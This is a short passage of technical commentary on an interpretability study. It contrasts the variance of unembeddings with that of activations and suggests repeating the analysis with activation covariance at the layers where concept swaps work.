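This study measures the variance of the unembeddings, and Acharya and colleagues note that the variance of activations may be arranged differently. So the result makes it more plausible that a concept can occupy a small share of an activation's variance, but does not explain the J-space figures. Repeating the analysis with the covariance of activations at the layers where the swaps work would test the connection directly.
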